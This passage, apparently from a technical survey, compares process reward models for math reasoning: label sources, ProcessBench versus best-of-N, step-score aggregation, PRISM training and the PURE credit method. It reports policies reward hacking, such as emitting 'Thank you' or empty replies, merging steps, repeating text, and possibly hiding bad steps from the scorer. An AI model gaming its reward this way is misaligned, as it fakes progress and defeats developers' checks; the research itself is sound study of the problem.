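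The team then compared sources of labels more carefully, fine-tuning the same 7-billion-parameter base model each time. For one new PRM, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct labeled the steps of each solution. Another was trained only on solutions where those labels agreed with the Monte Carlo labels.

| Source of step labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
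| Monte Carlo (the team's own) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Monte Carlo and language model agree | 350,000 | 65.7 | 46.3 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

This is better evidence about labels than the original ProcessBench comparison, in which the PRMs also had different base models. Here, two of the PRMs were trained on the same solutions, one with the team's Monte Carlo labels and the other with the language model's labels, so the six-point gap between them on ProcessBench comes from the labels. The human-labelled data still contain different problems and solutions from the rest.

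On ProcessBench, Monte Carlo labels work poorly for hard problems. The PRM trained on the team's Monte Carlo labels scored 74.0 on GSM8K, against 68.2 for the one trained on human labels from PRM800K. On OlympiadBench it scored 19.4 against 50.7, and it accepted only 41 per cent of the correct solutions. PRM800K contains no olympiad collection, so what a PRM learns from the human labels seems to carry over to harder mathematics.

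Best-of-8 gives almost the opposite ranking, with the PRM trained on the team's Monte Carlo labels first and the one trained on human labels near the bottom. Zhang and colleagues took this reversal as a sign that something was wrong with the best-of-N test, but it is safer to conclude that best-of-8 barely separates these PRMs. Their scores span only 1.6 points on best-of-8, compared with almost 28 on ProcessBench. About two-thirds of the Monte Carlo model's one-point lead over the human-labelled model comes from a single test set, Minerva Math, where it scored 41.9 against 37.1. Its average lead over the other six sets is less than 0.4 points.

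Filtering the Monte Carlo data raised its ProcessBench score by about six points but did not change its best-of-8 score. Filtering did no better than the language model's labels alone, so its benefit in this experiment was achieving the same result with less than half the data.

A larger experiment gave a bigger gain. Zhang and colleagues cut 3 million solutions to 1.5 million in the same way. With hard labels, the trained PRM's score rose from 40.2 to 66.5 on ProcessBench and from 65.4 to 67.2 on best-of-8, where it overtook majority voting. With soft labels, the ProcessBench score reached only 49.3. The team attributes this to soft labels often giving a correct step less than full marks because the completer sometimes fails later, which makes right and wrong steps harder to tell apart.

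The team's released PRMs follow this recipe. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores 67.6 on best-of-8 and 73.5 on ProcessBench, and the 72-billion-parameter version scores 69.3 and 78.3. Qwen models generated the solutions in both the training data and the best-of-8 test, so the conditions were favourable. When Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct generated the test solutions instead, the smaller PRM scored just below majority voting.

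### Why best-of-N can mislead

Zhang and colleagues identified three biases in the best-of-N test, one of which is that it rewards right answers that rest on flawed reasoning. People checked a random sample of the policy's solutions that reached the right answer and found an error in 5.1 per cent on GSM8K, 11.9 per cent on MATH, 27.4 per cent on OlympiadBench and 43.4 per cent on Omni-MATH. These shares are close to those in ProcessBench and likewise rise with difficulty.

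*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a right answer reached through flawed reasoning. Four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit, and the task is to find the fewest weighings on a balance that will identify it. The policy weighs the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins and treats the tilt as evidence about the counterfeit. Genuine coins would tilt the balance too, so the rest of the reasoning is unsupported, but the final answer of two weighings is right. Ye and colleagues had Claude judge 2,000 sampled solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found flawed reasoning in about 26 per cent of those with right answers.

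A strict PRM may lose points for rejecting solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. The loss would be small for a PRM that judged every step perfectly, because a solution without a wrong step normally ends in the right answer, and this PRM could pick one whenever the sample contained it. It would lose points only on problems where every right answer in the sample rests on an error. Real PRMs also miss errors, so a strict one may reject a right answer reached through a flawed step and then choose a wrong solution whose mistake it overlooked.

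PRMs that tolerate flawed reasoning cause the opposite problem, because a PRM that can't tell a lucky answer from a sound one still gets full credit for choosing the lucky one. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B picks a right answer on 47.6 per cent of the OlympiadBench problems. If it chose blindly among solutions with right answers, and 27.4 per cent of those solutions contained an error, it would pick a sound solution on only about 35 per cent of the problems.

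To measure this tolerance, Zhang and colleagues used the 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer despite an error. Averaged over the four subsets, the PRM trained on their Monte Carlo labels located the error in 22.2 per cent of cases, the one trained on a language model's labels in 26.2 per cent and the one trained on human labels in 38.2 per cent. These three PRMs ranked in the opposite order on best-of-8. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels was an exception to this pattern, as it was the worst on both tests, with 3.8 per cent here. Of the open PRMs the team tested, only its own two located more than half of these errors.

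The average is unstable because GSM8K supplies only 7 of the 521 cases but counts for a quarter of the score. Across all 521 cases, the 72-billion-parameter PRM located about 66 per cent of the errors, compared with the published average of 58.1 per cent.

Ye and colleagues measured tolerance with a test closer to selection. They ranked solutions with right answers by average step score, with a penalty for having only one step or too many, and discarded the lower half. This removed 66 per cent of the solutions with flawed reasoning, whereas discarding half at random would have removed 50 per cent. About 18 per cent of the remaining solutions were still flawed.

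The remaining bias concerns where PRMs give their lowest scores. When step scores are combined by taking their product or minimum, the lowest one has the most influence on the total. Zhang and colleagues counted how often it fell on the final step, which usually contains the answer. For the two EurusPRM models, which learned from outcomes, it did so in more than half of all solutions. The share was 44.5 per cent for Math-Shepherd, 42.2 per cent for Skywork-PRM-7B, and about 18 per cent for each of the team's own PRMs. If the lowest score were equally likely to fall on any step, an eight-step solution would have it on the last step 12.5 per cent of the time. The team concluded that tuning PRMs for best-of-N makes them close to outcome reward models.

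The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. Two PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels have even lower shares than the Qwen PRMs, at 9.1 and 9.8 per cent, but score below 30 on ProcessBench. One of them was trained on the same Math-Shepherd data as the model whose share is 44.5 per cent. A final step that states a wrong answer also deserves a low score, whichever step caused the mistake. A high share is a reason to examine a PRM more closely, but a low share doesn't show that it can judge reasoning.

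### How closely the two tests agree

Lee and Hockenmaier compared the ProcessBench and best-of-8 results published by Zhang and colleagues and found an R² of 0.69, meaning that a linear fit on one set of scores explains 69 per cent of the variation in the other. They describe this relationship as weaker than the one they found between two kinds of step error in PRMBench, but it would normally be considered fairly strong.

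The correlation between ProcessBench and best-of-8 scores depends almost entirely on two models. For the eleven PRMs in the Qwen group's main comparison, R² is 0.70. Without the two PRMs that the group released, which lead both tests by a wide margin, it falls to 0.11. Among the other nine, the PRM800K model has the highest ProcessBench score, 56.5, but it ties on best-of-8 with a PRM that scores only 26.6 on ProcessBench. A very good ProcessBench score may therefore predict good selection, but among ordinary PRMs the score barely predicts it.

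Experiments from 2026 support the same conclusion. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* compares six PRMs built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Its best-of-N figures are averages over three policies and over samples of 8, 32 and 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem.

| PRM | ProcessBench | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| LCA (the paper's own) | 40.2 | 55.2 |
| PQM | 38.1 | 52.0 |
| ImplicitPRM | 32.5 | 49.6 |
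| OmegaPRM | 30.8 | 46.1 |
| SCAN | 29.1 | 54.2 |
| MathShepherd | 27.8 | 53.8 |
| Majority vote | – | 50.2 |

LCA ranks first on both tests, but the other PRMs rank in a different order on each. SCAN, which cleans up Monte Carlo labels, is 9 points behind PQM on ProcessBench and 2 points ahead on selection. ImplicitPRM is third on ProcessBench but doesn't beat the majority vote on selection. The R² between the two scores is about 0.05 for these six PRMs. All six are weak by current standards, and a wider range of PRMs would probably show a stronger relationship.

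Gan and colleagues found a similar split within one model. They trained their PRM, which tracks whether earlier errors have been repaired, on a mixture of human step labels and final outcomes. Removing the step labels lowered its ProcessBench score from 65.8 to 56.2 but its best-of-N accuracy only from 74.4 to 74.2. Removing the outcomes lowered ProcessBench to 58.3 and best-of-N to 72.0. The split may be partly because they ranked solutions by the score after the last step, which is the score that training on outcomes adjusts.

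The clearest case is an outcome reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B. On best-of-8 it scores 68.9, just behind the PRM of the same size at 69.3. On ProcessBench, where Zhang and colleagues gave it each partial solution as though it were complete, it scores 38.9 against the PRM's 78.3. The PRM scored twice as high at finding errors but was barely better at choosing answers. With 64 solutions per problem and a partly different group of test sets, the outcome reward model led by 60.5 to 59.2, though that lead depends on getting four more of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME right.

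Step accuracy and accuracy on the outcome of whole runs correlate more strongly in *AgentProcessBench*, at 0.81 across its 20 judges (R² = 0.66). The judges range from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to leading commercial models, so general ability probably drives both accuracies. They also had to say whether a run succeeded, which is a different task from ranking several attempts.

### The case for each test

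Best-of-N tests PRMs on a task developers use them for, choosing among whole solutions. With an answer key, a developer can repeat the test with a new policy or new problems without paying for step labels, and the solutions will be new to the PRM. The test also uses the size of the PRM's scores, which ProcessBench reduces to a single choice of step. For developers who want more right answers to problems with short answers, best-of-N with their own policy is a better guide than ProcessBench, and it may show that an outcome reward model or a vote would do just as well.

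The test result also depends on which mistakes a PRM makes. In the simplified model of Agrawal and colleagues, a reward model that approves one in five wrong solutions can reach at most 83 per cent accuracy when half of the solutions are correct, and at most 21 per cent when only 5 per cent are correct. In the second case most of the solutions it approves are wrong, so selection on hard problems depends heavily on avoiding false approvals.

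Best-of-N leaves little room for PRMs to differ in score. On GSM8K, majority voting scores 96.7 and pass@8 is 98.1, so even a perfect PRM could gain only 1.4 points over the vote. Best-of-N also requires a final answer to check, which rules out most of the proofs in Hard2Verify.

A test with step labels is the better choice when someone will rely on the reasoning itself, for example to check a proof or to show a student where a solution went wrong. It shows whether a PRM rejects solutions that reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning, and it can reveal differences between PRMs that best-of-N misses. In the Qwen group's experiments, filtering improved the step-level score by 26 points but changed the best-of-8 score by less than 2. However, nobody has shown that an improvement of a few points on ProcessBench leads to better selection.

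### Four ways to combine step scores

Suppose a solution has $T$ steps with scores $s_1, \dots, s_T$ between 0 and 1. The table defines four common aggregation rules and applies them to two solutions, one with 30 steps that each score 0.97 and one with 5 steps that each score 0.90.

| Rule | Formula | 30 steps at 0.97 | 5 steps at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | $\prod_t s_t$ | 0.40 | 0.59 |
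| Minimum | $\min_t s_t$ | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Geometric mean | $\left(\prod_t s_t\right)^{1/T}$ | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Last step | $s_T$ | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The short solution scores higher under the product rule, even though the PRM rated every step of the long one more highly. The long solution scores higher under the other three rules.

Multiplying the step scores makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are. The product is then the probability that the whole solution is correct, and longer solutions tend to score lower because they have more places to go wrong. But this requires accurate probabilities. If a PRM never gives even an obviously correct step more than 0.97, every extra step lowers the product by at least 3%, and a policy that writes out its arithmetic or checks its answer will lose to one that skips steps.

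The minimum scores a solution by its weakest step. It is less sensitive to length, but longer solutions still tend to score lower. If the scores of correct steps vary evenly between 0.9 and 1, the lowest of 5 will average about 0.917 and the lowest of 30 about 0.903. The minimum also can't distinguish a solution with one doubtful step from a solution with ten.

The geometric mean removes the automatic penalty for length by taking the $T$th root of the product, but it can stay high when a long solution contains a bad step. If 29 steps score 0.97 and one scores 0.05, which marks that step as almost certainly wrong, the geometric mean is still 0.88, higher than for a solution with five steps at 0.85. The product and the minimum both score the flawed solution far below the five-step one.

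Using only the last step makes sense for a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels. Each score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that point, so the final score already takes the whole solution into account. Multiplying the scores counts the same doubt several times. For example, a successful attempt at a hard problem might score 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, while an attempt that starts well and then goes wrong might score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The products are 0.11 and 0.15, so multiplying selects the failed attempt, while the last-step rule selects the successful one. Zhang and colleagues point out, however, that a PRM used this way no longer judges the process, which is what it was meant to do.

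They also tested three of these rules on the PRMs from their label comparison. The figures are best-of-8 accuracies on the same solutions as before.

| Source of step labels | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (the team's own) | 64.1 | 65.9 | 66.7 |
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 64.9 | 64.3 | 65.4 |
| Language model | 65.6 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 65.6 | 64.9 | 64.7 |

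As predicted, the last-step rule works best for the Monte Carlo models, and the minimum works best for the other two. With the last-step rule, the PRM trained on the team's Monte Carlo labels beats the majority vote's 66.2, which it did not do with the product. With the minimum, it falls 1.5 points behind the human-labelled PRM. The apparent reversal between best-of-8 and ProcessBench therefore depends on multiplying the step scores.

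Other PRMs follow this pattern less closely. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, which another group trained with Math-Shepherd's method, scores 64.9 with the product and 63.1 with the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B does best with the product, at 67.6, and falls to 66.1 with the last step, just below the majority vote. A developer therefore has to try the rules on each PRM, preferably on problems outside the final test.

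A critic model can avoid the problem by comparing whole solutions. Zhang and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview mark each step of the eight solutions right or wrong, then chose the solution with the highest share of right steps. This gave an accuracy of 65.3 per cent. The share of right steps is a poor basis for choosing, because a solution with one fatal error in 20 steps still scores 95 per cent. When the same model instead compared solutions directly in a knockout tournament of seven comparisons, accuracy was 67.6 per cent, the same as with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

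### What happens when a step goes missing

Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, tested how strongly these rules respond to a missing step. The arithmetic suggests that the product should reward omissions. If a step with score $s_k$ disappears and the other scores stay the same, the logarithm of the product rises by

$$-\log s_k$$

which is positive whenever $s_k$ is below 1, whether or not the argument needed the step. The geometric mean rises only if the deleted score was below the solution's geometric mean. The minimum rises only if the deleted step was the single lowest one. In Zheng's example, a solution has scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. Deleting the 0.7 raises the product from 0.45 to 0.65, or by 43 per cent, and the geometric mean from 0.82 to 0.87, or by 5 per cent.

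In practice, the PRM scores the shortened solution from scratch. It may give the step after the gap a low score, which could cancel the gain, and the shortened solution still has to outscore the other candidates. An experiment is needed to find out how often the choice changes.

Zheng used seven models to score sets of 32 solutions that QwQ-32B-Preview wrote for GSM8K and MATH-500 problems. Five of the models are PRMs, including Math-Shepherd, two Skywork models and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and the other two are general reward models adapted to score partial solutions. Zheng copied one solution, deleted a necessary step but kept the final answer, and replaced another candidate in the set with the shortened copy. Zheng then checked whether this changed which solution each aggregation rule selected. Both rules use the same candidates and step scores, so any difference between their results comes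 from the rules themselves.

Averaged over the 14 combinations of model and problem collection, the choice changed 9.6 percentage points more often under the product than under the geometric mean (95 per cent interval 8.5 to 10.9). The difference was positive in all 14 combinations and statistically significant in 11 after a correction for multiple tests. On MATH-500 problems where both rules initially selected a correct answer, the choice changed in 17 to 22 per cent of cases under the product, depending on difficulty, and in 7 to 12 per cent under the geometric mean. The choice also changed more often under the product than under the minimum (by 10.1 points) or the last-step rule (by 12.7 points).

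Replacing a candidate could change the choice by removing the previous winner. Zheng therefore repeated the analysis without the cases where the previous winner was replaced, which left 96 per cent of the data, and found a difference of 9.9 points. Every change in this smaller set was a switch to the shortened copy.

The effect varied widely between scoring models, reaching 26.7 points for one adapted reward model on GSM8K. For the Qwen PRM, in the analysis without removed winners, the choice changed on 12 of 397 GSM8K problems under the product and on 7 under the geometric mean. On MATH-500, the counts were 17 and 11 out of 302. Neither difference is statistically significant under an exact test. A better PRM may lower the scores around a gap enough to offset most of the product's bonus, but Zheng did not have the data to measure this.

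The choice of rule also had little effect on the Qwen PRM's accuracy. On the original solutions, without deletions, both rules chose a right answer for 447 of 500 GSM8K problems. On MATH-500, the product was right for 372 of 500 and the geometric mean for 369. Yet the two rules picked different solutions for 121 GSM8K problems and 216 MATH-500 problems. In most of those cases both picks had the right answer, so best-of-N accuracy barely reflects how often the choice of rule changes the argument the user receives.

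It is less clear whether those different arguments are better or worse. When people compared 420 pairs of solutions from the unedited sets, there was no majority preference in 374. In 200 pairs selected because a deletion had caused a disagreement, a majority favoured the geometric mean's choice in 113 and the product's in 1, with no preference in 84. Because of how those pairs were selected, they can't show how often the product's choices are worse in ordinary use.

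Zheng acknowledges that the benchmark covers only two collections of mathematics problems, a single policy and one kind of edit. A changed choice doesn't prove that the new solution is worse, and there is no evidence that a rule with fewer changes gives more right answers. The similar accuracies don't prove that the rules are equally good, since the MATH-500 results are compatible with an advantage of up to 2 points for the product. The published data lack the step scores of the shortened solutions, so other researchers would have to run the PRMs again to test a new aggregation rule on the same deletions. Zheng withdrew an earlier claim that three experts had independently confirmed the human judgements, after finding that the experts' completed forms were identical files.

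## When the policy is trained or searched against the scores

In best-of-N selection, the PRM only chooses among solutions the policy has already finished, but in guided search and reinforcement learning, its scores also influence what the policy writes. PRM mistakes too rare to matter on a benchmark can then determine the outcome of the search or training.

### How rare mistakes become common

Suppose that 1 per cent of a policy's solutions to a problem are wrong but score higher than any correct one. On a fixed set of solutions, this flaw costs the PRM about one point of accuracy. A system that samples $N$ solutions and keeps the highest-scoring one returns a wrong answer whenever at least one of the overrated solutions appears, which has probability

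$$1 - 0.99^N$$

This rises from 1 per cent for one sample to 15 per cent for 16, 47 per cent for 64 and 92 per cent for 256. More sampling makes the result worse, even though the policy and the PRM stay the same.

In guided search, a high score for one wrong step early on can eliminate all the correct alternatives. Suppose the policy proposes four candidates at each of ten steps and the system extends only the highest-scoring one. If 1 per cent of all candidates are wrong but score highest at their step, the search follows at least one wrong step in about a third of its attempts.

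Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. A common objective rewards high scores but penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Agrawal and colleagues use the known solution to this objective to show why overrated text is dangerous:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The score $r$ appears in an exponent, so a modest overestimate has a large effect. Suppose 1 per cent of the starting policy's outputs are wrong but score 0.95, and everything else scores 0.6. The best policy under this objective produces the overrated outputs 25 per cent of the time with $\beta$ = 0.1, and 92 per cent of the time with $\beta$ = 0.05.

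Training can also expose PRM flaws that a benchmark is too small to reveal. A mistake that occurs once in 10,000 solutions would probably be missing from a set the size of ProcessBench. A training run that samples 512 solutions per update would produce it about 26 times in 500 updates even if its frequency stayed constant, and high scores from the PRM make it more frequent. Studies that test PRMs on altered inputs have also found that good benchmark results do not guarantee reliable scores on unusual text.

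### PRISM: learning to rank steps

In June 2026, Agrawal and colleagues presented PRISM, a training method meant to reduce the tendency to approve plausible but wrong steps, which they call *overcredit bias*. On PRMBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepts 95 per cent of the correct steps but also 69 per cent of the flawed ones. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the bias to the surplus of correct steps in the training data and to the usual training loss, which treats each step separately. The bias is common but not universal. In their comparison, GenPRM-7B catches 74 per cent of the flawed steps and accepts only 52 per cent of the correct ones.

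PRISM trains the PRM on pairs of steps that continue the same unfinished solution, one right and one wrong. If their scores are $r^+$ and $r^-$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the difference into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the right step scores 0.85 and the wrong one, which differs only by a slip at the end, scores 0.80. The usual loss pushes the 0.80 hard towards 0, which may also lower the PRM's scores for the sound reasoning that the two steps share. PRISM's loss only widens the gap.

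In the formula above, the relative probability of two steps depends on the difference between their scores, so Agrawal and colleagues argue that this difference is what matters in use. But this holds only for steps that continue the same text. Best-of-N requires scores that are comparable between different solutions, and the loss does not ensure this, because adding 0.3 to both scores leaves it unchanged.

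The human labels in PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. To get more, the team used a later step from the same solution as the wrong step in a pair. In the baker's problem, after "7 × 12 = 84", the right continuation is "84 − 30 = 54" and the wrong one could be "The answer is 54", which is true but premature. This raised the number of pairs to about 220,000 without new human labels. PRISM therefore also learns the order of steps in an argument as well as their validity, and it may penalise a strong policy for skipping an obvious step.

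Training starts with pairs that the PRM already scores far apart and moves on to closer ones. The team discarded pairs in which the PRM scored the wrong step higher, because these are hard to learn from reliably. The discarded pairs are also the clearest examples of overcredit bias, so PRISM has to correct such cases indirectly. The main training run used about 132,000 pairs.

### Fewer false approvals, but no higher F1 on ProcessBench

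Applying PRISM to Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reduced the share of flawed PRMBench steps that the model accepted from 69.3 to 47.1 per cent, but raised the share of correct steps that it rejected from 4.3 to 12.7 per cent. Its overall PRMScore rose from 65.5 to 68.0. The pairwise loss seems essential, because a model trained on the enlarged data with the usual loss still accepted 67.0 per cent of the flawed steps. The score for circular reasoning rose from 55.0 to 66.0, while the score for confident falsehoods fell from 78.5 to 75.6.

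Raising any PRM's threshold can make it accept fewer flawed steps, but Agrawal and colleagues found that PRISM also improved the trade-off between accepting flawed steps and rejecting correct ones across a range of thresholds.

On ProcessBench, the trade-off brought no overall gain. The table compares the original PRM with PRISM after its third stage of training.

| Subset | Errors located | Correct solutions accepted | Balanced F1 |
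|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.0 → 73.4 | 96.4 → 93.8 | 81.8 → 82.4 |
| MATH | 67.0 → 72.6 | 91.1 → 82.0 | 77.2 → 77.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 54.6 → 58.5 | 85.5 → 72.6 | 66.7 → 64.8 |
| Omni-MATH | 54.8 → 57.8 | 83.4 → 72.6 | 66.1 → 64.8 |

PRISM located more errors on every subset, but it also rejected many more correct solutions to the olympiad problems. Agrawal and colleagues say PRISM improves F1 on both benchmarks, but in these figures the ProcessBench average falls from about 73 to about 72.

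### PRISM in selection, search and training

The team then used both PRMs for best-of-N selection and guided search, on 100 problems from MATH-500, the 2024 AIME competition and the coding test LiveCodeBench. Most of the policies were Qwen models, whose style is familiar to the PRM. The team also tested an unfamiliar policy, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the MATH-500 problems.

PRISM did better than the original PRM in every setting, by up to 22 per cent in guided search and 33 per cent in best-of-N. The best-of-N gains were especially large with the Llama policy. This suggests that cutting false approvals helps most when the text is unfamiliar, but the evidence comes from one small model. It is weak evidence about policies much stronger than the PRM, such as those whose proofs sharply lowered PRM scores on Hard2Verify.

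These tests did not simply keep the highest-scoring solution. They used a weighted vote, which adds up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer $a$ and picks the answer with the largest total:

$$V(a) = \sum_{s:\ \text{answer}(s)=a} v(s)$$

Suppose three solutions to the baker's problem reach 54, the right answer, and score 0.9 each, while four reach 44 and score 0.8 each. Plain best-of-N picks the highest-scoring solution and gets 54, but the weighted vote gives 44, by 3.2 to 2.7. If the PRM scored the wrong solutions 0.6 each, the vote would give 54. Lowering the scores of wrong solutions can therefore improve the weighted vote even when the PRM already ranked the solutions correctly. PRISM's lead might be smaller under plain best-of-N.

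Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several solutions to a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table shows the policy's accuracy after training with each PRM.

| PRM used for training | GSM8K | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva | Olympiad | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.2 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
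| PRISM | 42.5 | 9.6 | 15.8 | 5.9 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

The gain on GSM8K is large. The AMC gain is probably five more correct answers out of 83, and the policy did slightly worse on two of the harder sets. The comparison also omits the policy's scores from before training, so it does not show whether either PRM improved the policy.

Agrawal and colleagues' argument for tolerating wrongful rejections is more convincing for search than for training, because training on a low score for a correct solution makes the policy less likely to write that solution again. PRISM's tripled rate of wrongful rejection may therefore harm training.

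Only some of the step-level results predicted the gains in use. PRMScore rose along with accuracy in selection and search, but ProcessBench's balanced F1 would have predicted no gain or a small loss. Accuracy on erroneous solutions was a better guide because it rose on all four subsets. F1 hid this improvement by combining it with the drop in accuracy on correct solutions. Because the test compares only one type of PRM before and after one training method, it cannot show that fewer false approvals reliably lead to better search.

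### Why adding up step scores fails

*Reward hacking* means that a policy raises its reward without getting better at the task. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trace much of the reward hacking seen with PRMs to the way reinforcement learning usually assigns credit. The standard method judges a step by its *return*, the sum of its own reward and all later ones, often with later rewards discounted. Their alternative, PURE, uses the lowest score instead of the sum, as many best-of-N tests do.

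In one nine-step solution from their training data, the first three steps only plan the work and the other six carry it out. This PRM marks a step as wrong by giving it a negative score.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Return, using the sum | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
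| Return, using the lowest score | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | 0 | 0 |

With the sum, training makes the three planning steps more likely and all six solution steps less likely, including the two that scored 0.90 and 0.70. The policy learns to earn reward by planning and never attempting the problem. It can also earn more reward by lengthening a solution with steps that score well.

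PURE gives every step up to and including the worst one, $w$, the worst step's score, and gives later steps nothing:

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & t \le w \\ 0 & t > w \end{cases}$$

A flawed solution then becomes less likely as a whole, as it would if the reward depended only on a wrong final answer. Extra steps cannot raise the return above the range of a single score. In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smooth version that multiplies each score by a weight

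$$\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}$$

and then adds up the results. With a small temperature $T$, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. They set $T$ to 0.1, so the second-worst step still counts a little. This version needs no other change to the training code.

### What happened when PURE trained on a PRM

Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K. It scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the best PRM in the original 2024 results. They then trained policies on about 8,000 MATH problems with three kinds of reward: PRM scores alone, a check of the final answer alone, or PRM scores on all problems plus an answer check on a tenth of them.

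When the policy was trained on the sum of the PRM's step scores, training collapsed at training step 25, even when the reward included answer checks. The policy's average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell from 39.5 per cent before training to about 30 per cent by step 80. When the policy was trained on the lowest step score, using only the PRM, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. Reward hacking began at step 270, with the share of right answers falling sharply while the PRM's reward rose. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in all their experiments that used only PRM scores.

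By that stage the policy had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM reads from left to right, so its score for such a reply can't reflect the fact that no solution follows. The reply also contains no mathematical error, so a PRM trained only to find wrong steps has no clear basis for rejecting it.

Another form of hacking came from an unsuitable baseline, the average that training subtracts from each reward. The baseline penalised solutions with more steps, so the policy learned to put everything into one very long step, which left the PRM with no separate steps to judge. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by changing the baseline. They think fixing the empty replies would require a different kind of PRM or some checked answers.

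Adding answer checks for about 800 of the 8,000 problems kept training stable. In an earlier account of the project, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) say that this mixture allowed them to train for 500 steps. It also gave the best results with Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy:

| Reward | Average of five tests | AMC23 | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5 | 47.5 | 37.5 |
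| Answer check only | 48.3 | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| PRM only | 48.3 | 60.0 | 45.4 |
| PRM and a tenth of the answers | 53.3 | 82.5 | 46.0 |

*Stop Summation* reports an average of 49.3 for the PRM-only policy, but that policy's five scores average 48.3, the same as for answer checks alone. Nearly all of the mixture's lead comes from nine more correct answers on AMC23, which has 40 problems. With the two other policies the team trained, the mixture leads by about 2.5 to 3.5 points even without AMC23, which is better evidence that it helps.

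Both policies trained with PRM scores also learned faster, matching the answer-only policy's accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30 per cent of the training steps. This is a strong argument for using a PRM when a developer has few checkable answers. But the accuracies in the table come from each run's best checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy), so the PRM-only result is from before the hacking and does not show its effect.

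Even having a tenth of the answers does not always prevent collapse. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM scores, with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, training collapsed at step 365. Until step 360, none of the responses that passed the answer check were highly repetitive or reached the length limit. From step 361, the check rewarded some responses with these faults because their final answers were right. The PRM did not penalise the repetition because its training data contained nothing like it. Giving these responses no reward barely helped, because the policy began repeating itself in ways that the repetition measure missed.

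### Benchmark accuracy and training results

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared benchmark accuracy with results in use for far more reward models. These models give one score to a whole response, so the findings apply to PRMs only by analogy. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including mathematics, factual accuracy and safety. In most areas, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four.

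In the best-of-N experiment, 113 reward models chose among 16 responses to each prompt in seven other tests. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the accuracy of the responses it chose was 0.87, so the benchmark is quite useful for choosing a reward model for best-of-N. However, the models vary widely in quality, so the correlation may be weaker among models of similar quality, as it was for ProcessBench.

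Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 of their reward models using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The weakest reward models produced weaker policies, but suitable reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that scored around 60.

It mattered more whether the reward model and the policy came from the same line of models. Reward models built from a different starting model often failed to improve the policy, even with top benchmark scores. Training the reward model on a different set of prompts also hurt, though less. Scores on the other benchmarks the team examined also correlated well with best-of-N results but poorly with training results. Malik and colleagues conclude that benchmark accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient. They advise developers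 to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than use the model itself.

The spread of a reward model's scores may also matter. Malik and colleagues cite a finding by Razin and colleagues that the variance of these scores affects training. If a reward model ranks every response correctly but scores them all between 0.70 and 0.71, the policy has little to learn from. Neither accuracy nor balanced F1 measures this spread.

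### When the policy learns to leave things out

A PRM can score only what the policy writes down, so training on its scores may teach the policy to hide bad steps instead of avoiding them.

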